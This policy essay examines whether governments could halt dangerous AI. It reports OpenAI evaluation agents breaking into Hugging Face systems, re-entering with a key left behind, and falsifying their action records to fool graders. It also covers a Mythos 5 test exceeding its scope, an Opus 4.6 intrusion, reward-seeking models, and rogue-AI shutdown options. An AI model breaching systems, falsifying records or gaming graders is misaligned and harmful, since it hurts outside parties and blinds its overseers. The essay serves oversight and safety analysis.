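| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity. OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down everything using that family of research models. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference on the main model involved and on models derived from it. |
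| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another saved version from the same family, which it had missed. |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days before OpenAI's alert, and OpenAI took ten more days to find the last version in use. OpenAI did not itself stop the attack. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and AI agents with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues add that many of the attacking agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they identified.

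Ending those runs did not undo their effects. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found a secret key and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping a process therefore does little good unless someone also removes what it left behind.

Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in this, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scoring software. Such falsifications could also mislead a person using the records to decide whether to stop a run.

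OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. Faster agents might not leave that much time, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

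Ordinary safeguards help too. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT. This protection depends on developers leaving the safeguards on while they test for dangerous abilities.

### OpenAI's training pause

Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which now uses about 20 per cent as much computing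 power as what it monitors. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller ones continued.

OpenAI paused not only because of the break-in but also because it had found signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused any AI development over safety.

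OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can halt its most important training for a few weeks and then restart it piece by piece, but OpenAI chose what to stop and for how long. Companies can also easily withdraw commitments to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause training. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

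### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the break-in, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off a commercial model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

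The government used export control powers, which normally restrict sales of goods and technology abroad. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of its kind and notes that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the order did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if such findings justified a suspension, no developer could release a new frontier model. It still supported giving the government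 power to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic's complaint about the process is persuasive, even though the company was defending its own product and outsiders cannot judge the government's case without seeing it. An order without stated reasons gives a company little idea what it must fix and is easier to abuse.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against a weakness that Amazon researchers had identified. Customers regained access from 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

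The suspension worked quickly because Anthropic was an American company that obeyed the order and had kept the weights private. If either model had been free to download, the same order would have left every existing copy running. The order also covered only access and, as Anthropic described it, did not stop the company's American staff from using the models or training better ones.

### Copied weights and proof of deletion

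OpenAI did not say that it had destroyed the research model behind the July attack. It moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. Keeping the saved versions makes sense for an investigation, but it means the company could start the model again. A rival state or a worried public might want proof that a dangerous model no longer exists.

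Inspectors can prove that one storage drive no longer holds a model's weights by filling it with their own random data and then reading all of it back. If every bit matches and the drive has no hidden capacity, it has no room left for the weights.

Inspectors cannot prove that no other copy of a model's weights exists. Destroying a missile in front of inspectors eliminates that missile, but deleting a model's weights does not affect other copies, which work as well as the original. Making a copy also leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice. Stored at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and every reason to be thorough, yet it took ten days to find one version of its model. A foreign inspector would have far less access, and the owner might be hiding the copy.

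Encryption helps a little. If a developer keeps every copy encrypted and then destroys the key, all the copies become useless at once. However, chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone could have saved a readable version earlier. Someone could also have kept a copy of the key. The developer would have to prove that neither had happened.

Because it is so hard to prove that a model has been deleted, a treaty would have to rely on monitoring the chips that could run it. This would be difficult, since one server may be enough. These difficulties make it much more valuable to prevent weights from leaking and to decide before training whether a model should exist.

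### How ready the tools for a halt are

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures that could help stop dangerous AI work across countries, and grade how ready each was in July 2025. A measure graded "high" has no remaining technical obstacles, one graded "medium" needs significant work, and one graded "low" has no working prototype or has important parts that are still undefined.

| Area | High | Medium | Low |
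|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Track shipments; inspect data centres periodically; monitor them continuously | Move chips into a few registered data centres | Location tracking built into chips |
| Making chips | Watch for new factories; shut factories down verifiably | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect factories | Check that new chips contain the required controls |
| Monitoring compute | Set compute thresholds; monitor or restrict whole data centres | Set capability thresholds; decide which data centres to monitor; build chips that can only run models | Controls inside chips; monitoring by software; limits on consumer computers |
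| Monitoring developers | Mandatory reports; outside tests; spying; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; auditors inside companies | AI auditors |
| Preventing spread | Limit who can use a model; limit open release | Protect weights; protect algorithms | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that nobody can retrain for harm |
| Restricting research | Track key researchers; instruct models not to help with AI research | Define and ban dangerous research; monitor researchers | |

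The table has 15 measures rated high, 12 medium and 8 low. Governments already have most of the blunt tools, such as shutting chip factories or restricting whole data centres. Many of the selective tools, which would stop dangerous work while ordinary uses of the same chips continue, are rated low. A halt ordered today would therefore do more collateral damage than one ordered after several years of engineering, which makes leaders less likely to order it.

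The grades are the researchers' preliminary estimates and cover only the technology. Closing a chip factory is technically simple, but that doesn't mean Taiwan is likely to agree to it. Some grades are also out of date. For example, placing auditors inside companies now looks more practical because METR's staff have been working inside Anthropic.

Barnett and colleagues propose two plans. In "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm. They deal with the immediate emergency and then monitor compute worldwide. This plan needs many of the measures in the table, including some of the least ready.

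The other plan, a "Chip Production Moratorium", would stop the manufacture of new AI chips. It needs much less inspection, because there are only dozens of advanced factories and rivals can easily tell whether they are operating. The researchers think it could delay dangerous AI by decades if it started early enough, since they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years. But it would not stop a system already running on existing chips.

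### Emergency options against a rogue AI

In the worst case, a system has copied itself around the world and nobody knows where all the copies are. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three things the United States might try on its own at short notice. It assumes an AI that threatens human survival or the US government, so enormous damage might be acceptable if it stopped the AI.

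The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack.

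Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but there is no single switch. Vermeer considers three routes:

- **The routing system**, which directs traffic between networks. The government would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States.
- **The address directory**, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States, so this is the most practical route. Local copies of the directory would keep most sites reachable for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
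- **The physical connections.** Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. More than 1,000 exchange points exist, however, and some companies have private cables.

Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet themselves.

The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One type would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer thinks these tools might be more effective than the other options, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control. Strict limits on the second type would make it safer but might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

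He concludes that no existing option is likely to be reliable, but this applies only once a rogue AI has spread widely. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify specific targets.

The hard part may be identifying which AI systems to stop. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. The Hugging Face case shows how difficult that can be. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced its security incident, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It took three more days to discover that OpenAI's agents were involved, although both companies were cooperating and the agents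 were running on OpenAI's computers.

Vermeer wants governments to plan together before any crisis, because coordinated local shutdowns are more promising than one country acting alone. They would need no new technology to agree on who may order a data centre to close, how companies should share evidence of an attack, and how to warn other nuclear powers about emergency measures.

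## Can technical safety work replace these controls?

No emergency option looks reliable against a rogue AI that has spread, so building systems that nobody needs to stop would be much better. If technical safety work could produce such systems, governments would have far less reason to cap training runs, inspect data centres or prepare for a halt.

Technical safety work could replace these controls only if its methods worked on the strongest models, every capable developer used them, and there was good evidence that they had worked.

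### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic considers the models unlikely to be good at acting covertly and "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

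From each line of evidence alone, Anthropic concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if no single cause could make several of them misleading. One possible cause is that models behave well only when they recognise a test. This would undermine both the current tests and the good record of earlier models, and Anthropic lists undetected awareness of testing among the limitations of its case. If severe hidden misalignment did exist throughout a model, Anthropic thinks it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

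In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

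An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve. A developer that had shown its safeguards to be sound could at least try to extend its argument to the next model, but one that relies on its model being too weak to cause a catastrophe has to start again each time. METR's measurements suggest that this will happen often. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has already raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

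A model can also appear safe because incidents have gone undetected. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four already known, which is reassuring, but it came seven months after the incident.

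Other safeguards have also failed unnoticed. According to the same blog post, Anthropic worsened an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its screening software that it had overlooked for eleven months. Some safeguards are switched off, as OpenAI's monitor was during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that on many occasions "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

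The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This rate does not predict how the model behaves for ordinary customers, but it shows that alignment training alone was not enough to prevent such actions by one of the strongest models available.

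### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually software or another model, rewards the model being trained. The developer hopes the model learns to do the job well, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model look the same as long as the grader rewards doing the job well.

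For example, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. They left a stray note in the prompt indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure this tendency without relying on what a model says about itself. A model may distrust a claim in its prompt, so they changed its beliefs by training it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

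grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader prefers them − share of compact loops when the other authority prefers them

If the first copy wrote compact loops 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. A model influenced by neither the grader nor the other authority would have a gap of about zero. Comparing two copies matters because a single copy might write more compact loops just from exposure to so much text about them.

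The team applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found it could not finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. The early version's behaviour changed much less. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave the same result.

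The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. The researchers also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the favoured authority each time.

The main result comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't show that the released version of o3 behaves this way. The method doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the finding weakens the case for relying on good test results, because punishing a reward-seeking model for lying may only teach it that this particular grader penalizes lies.

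Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and 95 per cent of sound models pass a safety test. If only 20 per cent of faulty models pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If 80 per cent of faulty models have learned to behave well when graded and therefore pass, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.6 per cent. More tests of the same kind would add little, because the same faulty models would probably pass those too.

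### AI systems as safety researchers

AI could help safety research keep up with capabilities, but a reward-seeking AI agent, one that has learned to please its grader, may produce research that looks convincing and is wrong. People can catch these mistakes when the goal is easy to measure, such as making a model agree less often with users who are wrong. Mistakes are harder to catch in research on hidden misalignment, which has no easy measure, and a fix that works on a small model may not work on a frontier model that can tell when it is being tested.

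Automation could speed up capabilities research more than safety research on faults that nobody knows how to measure, because much capabilities research has a clear score to improve, such as the share of programming tasks a model completes.

### One careless developer

A single careless developer can outweigh several careful ones. Suppose five companies can build a dangerous model. Four are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The fifth is careless and has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

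1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 23%

If the four careful companies halve their risk, the total falls only to about 22 per cent.

| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| The four careful companies halve their risk | 21.6% |
| The four careful companies remove their risk entirely | 20.0% |
| The fifth company halves its risk to 10% | 13.5% |
| The fifth company cuts its risk to 5% | 8.7% |
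| The fifth company becomes as careful as the others | 4.9% |
| Governments stop the fifth company | 3.9% |
| A sixth company appears that is as careless as the fifth | 38.5% |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the companies' failures are independent. But companies copy one another's methods, so a single flaw could affect all of them. They could also learn from one another's near misses.

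The example still shows why safety methods should be easy to adopt. A method that halved the fifth company's risk would lower the total about six times as much as halving the risk at all four of the others. If the fifth company adopts a mediocre technique because it takes almost no time or money, that could prevent far more harm than a brilliant technique that delays every model by six months and may appeal only to companies that are already careful. This is the best argument for the "race to the top", and it gives safety researchers a good reason to make their methods easy to copy.

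Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because it is hard to share detailed information privately with competitors. Those documents usually leave out the practical detail another company would need to copy the work. Publishing more of that detail could reduce the risk at the fifth company without any new law.

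Some developers will refuse even a free safety method, perhaps because they don't believe in the danger or because they want the dangerous capability. Governments could make safety measures a condition of buying chips or selling a model. Cotra expects that making the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low will probably require technical standards enforced across the whole industry and internationally.

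Outside checks are still far from universal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developer did, and neither did SpaceX. Companies that volunteer for such a study are also less likely to be careless.

The last row of the table shows another problem with relying on technical work alone. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, more developers will be able to build one, and technical work will be enough only if every new developer also adopts the safety methods. Chip controls can limit the number of new developers, which no safety technique can do.

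### What governance needs from safety research

To stop dangerous AI development, governments must be able to recognise it. Amodei's pacing rules and Wagman's warning signs both depend on tests that show when a model has crossed a given threshold, but those tests are becoming less useful. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research are saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

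A company without good tests has to rely on opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and judged that the company had not adequately supported it. The conclusion may still have been right, but a survey of 16 of the company's own employees would be a weak basis for a government to decide whether to order a halt.

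Compute thresholds are a crude limit, partly because researchers understand AI safety poorly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that, ideally, countries would allow a dangerous project only after an international body had approved its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The paper uses compute thresholds as a stand-in because researchers don't know enough to say what a good safety case would contain. Better safety science would therefore let governments replace the thresholds with a limit that tracks danger more closely.

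Monitoring depends on technical work too. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read them. Anthropic had Claude do it instead. International inspectors checking what data centres were doing would face the same problem on a larger scale. They would need AI reviewers that neither government could corrupt and that did not tend to overlook faults in similar systems.

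*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes that countries build AI systems that refuse to help violate an agreement. According to the paper, this is probably feasible for the models of late 2024 after a few years of work, but possibly as hard as alignment for much more capable ones. A treaty that relied on such refusals would therefore be least reliable for the most capable systems, which are the ones it would mainly be meant to restrain.

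Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for verifying companies' safety claims is premature. Most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Outside investigators should first produce and publish more evidence, so that scientists with no stake in the companies can judge both the evidence and the investigators' work. This seems right, though it would be harder for governments than paying for audits, because auditors can work from a checklist while the methods Cotra wants still have to be invented.

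### What a halt needs if it is to end

A halt gives people time to make the next system safer, but they still have to do the safety research. Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk, a rate invented for illustration. The risk would be 6.6 per cent after a five-year halt and 2.1 per cent after ten years. If safety research stopped as well, the risk would still be 20 per cent whenever development resumed.

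Such a halt would still have some value, because it would delay the risk and governments could use the time to strengthen defences. But it would have to last forever to prevent the catastrophe. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They want it to last until researchers have "justified confidence" that development can resume without catastrophic risk.

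A halt need not stop most current safety research. For example, repeating the reward-seeking experiment on gpt-oss-120b with 100 million tokens of invented documents would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for each copy of the model. This follows from the usual formula, 6 × (5.1 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, because the model uses only about 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. The total is about a three-thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. The draft also lets people keep using existing models, so tests of their behaviour could continue.

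Researchers would also have no newer models to study, which is the harder problem. They could not check whether a method that works on today's models still works on stronger ones, and Amodei's complaint about studying human psychology through bacteria might apply again. The ban on research that makes AI more capable could also prohibit useful safety work. Training on human ratings, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful. A halt meant to be temporary would need exceptions for supervised experiments, but cheaters could use any exception to hide banned work.

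Blind trials are one way to test whether researchers are ready to resume. One team would secretly train some models to have hidden faults, and another would try to find them among sound ones. The reward-seeking study did something similar on a small scale when it identified which authority each model had learned to favour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method misses fewer than 1 per cent of faulty models, the second team would need to catch about 300 faulty models without missing any, because a method that misses 1 per cent would do that only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The team would also have to raise few false alarms, since otherwise it could pass by calling every model faulty.

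Even a perfect score would show only that the method finds faults like the planted ones. Faults that arise by accident in a more capable model might look different. Development should therefore resume in small steps, with new blind trials at each step and a continued ability to stop again if the method begins to fail. Governments would have to agree on the pass mark before the halt, because every country will prefer the mark that suits its interests once it knows who would benefit from resuming.

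### If alignment proves easy, or very hard

How far technical work can replace governance depends heavily on how hard alignment is. A graph by Anthropic's Chris Olah shows a range of possible difficulty, from trivial, to as hard as inventing the steam engine, the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP (an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science), to impossible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, uses the graph to explain why someone can think most current models are "pretty well aligned" and still be very worried about later ones.

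If alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, developers can solve it by fixing faults as they find them. The methods should become cheap and standard, and technical work could replace most limits on how fast careful companies develop AI. Governments would still have to deal with developers that refused to use the methods and with people who deliberately misused a model, because even a perfectly obedient model would follow harmful instructions.

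If it is more like the Apollo programme, success is possible but takes years of organised effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe its methods can solve the problem, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problem is well beyond those methods. In the Apollo case, faster research shortens the delay a society needs, and a longer delay partly makes up for slow research. But a company cannot create much delay alone. CA23 (2026), in the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for alignment work when it matters most. At the rate of progress in the example above, a month would cut a 20 per cent risk by less than half a percentage point.

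If alignment is harder still, no safety method will be ready in time, and only a halt would prevent the danger. MIRI takes this view in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Safety research would still be needed to persuade governments that the danger is real, and later to tell them whether it has passed.

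Technical safety work and these controls can partly substitute for each other, however hard it is to make AI safe. For example, reliable monitoring inside a company can justify a looser limit on its training runs, and strict limits can make up for weak monitoring. But developers may refuse to use a safety method, and no such method can bring back stolen weights. Inspectors also can't tell whether a model is aligned by counting chips.

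Governments have to decide on these controls before they know how hard alignment is, and they may not be able to learn this from how well models behave. A model that has learned to please its graders can pass the same tests as an aligned one. A run of good results is therefore a reason to relax particular limits step by step, but not a strong enough one to give up the ability to halt AI.

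## Who could misuse a power to halt AI, and what would it cost?

A government that can halt dangerous AI can also halt AI that it merely dislikes. Heim and colleagues favour some controls on compute but warn that intrusive ones could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They add that "some things are better ungoverned". Officials could spy on lawful computing, punish companies or countries for political reasons, or shield today's leading companies from competition. Even a halt ordered in good faith could delay AI's benefits or lose them altogether. If the halt depended on a remote off switch, a hacker might take control of it.

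### Surveillance of lawful computing

How much officials learn about ordinary users depends on the type of control. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents, when the customer uses them and how much internet traffic they generate. Heim and colleagues point out that this information can help distinguish training from inference, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. A government could therefore learn a good deal about who is training large models without reading anyone's messages.

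Stricter schemes collect more data. Cankaya's plan for checking data centres hides customers' messages from foreign inspectors, but the data centre has to store those messages, perhaps for months, so that inspectors can test a sample. Police in the data centre's own country could then demand them. Large stores of records also attract thieves, and Sastry and colleagues fear that leaks would expose trade secrets and make data centres easier to attack.

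R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation. This objection would be exaggerated if the bill only required large developers to report their training runs, but it also bans possession of some models, which is hard to enforce without inspecting people's computers. The concern is stronger for MIRI's draft treaty, under which officials would track researchers and compute limits would have to fall towards the level of home computers as algorithms improved.

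### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a government can use a security law against an AI company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

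Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

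Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. She found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, and said that judges owe the Pentagon more deference on national security.

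The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology industry association, explains that the law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this covered only hostile actors. The majority held that a company's motives don't matter, because "manipulate" only means to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" something. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception.

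On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

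The Pentagon did not halt Anthropic, which could still train models and sell them to other customers. Any customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes. The June order that suspended two of Anthropic's models was much closer to a halt. The Pentagon case matters here mainly because two judges read the law so broadly. They applied words such as "manipulate" to contract terms that an American company had stated openly, so judges could read a law that let officials stop any "dangerous" system just as broadly. The case doesn't show that officials would abuse such a law, since the courts disagree about whether the Pentagon abused this one.

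The ruling could also discourage companies from keeping a shutdown capability. The majority read "deny", another word in the law, as "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a developer that could switch off its model remotely might look like a supply-chain risk to any agency that used the model.

Control over chips gives governments similar leverage over other countries. A country that relies on American chips could lose them in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China joint control over who gets chips. Using the controls for political ends would also weaken them. Sastry and colleagues warn that countries cut off from chips have more reason to build their own supply chain, which outsiders would find much harder to monitor.

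### The charge of regulatory capture

Many of the most prominent calls for limits on AI come from the leading AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies are shaping the rules to serve themselves, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

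Sacks had already made much of his case. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they were worried, but he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and opposed a government approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In October he criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

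He has a point about start-ups. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of rated speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. If tests and audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 10 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but 0.05 per cent at one that earns $10 billion. Congress could add a revenue test, as California did for its safety frameworks, but that would exempt small companies even if they are careless.

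Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is less convincing. A company that slows alone falls behind, and competitors that agree to slow together may break the antitrust law he wants to keep in force. A limit set by the government would make such an agreement unnecessary. Product liability is also a weak deterrent when the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns. Constantin notes that Europe will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December, so there will soon be some evidence on how well liability works for ordinary harms.

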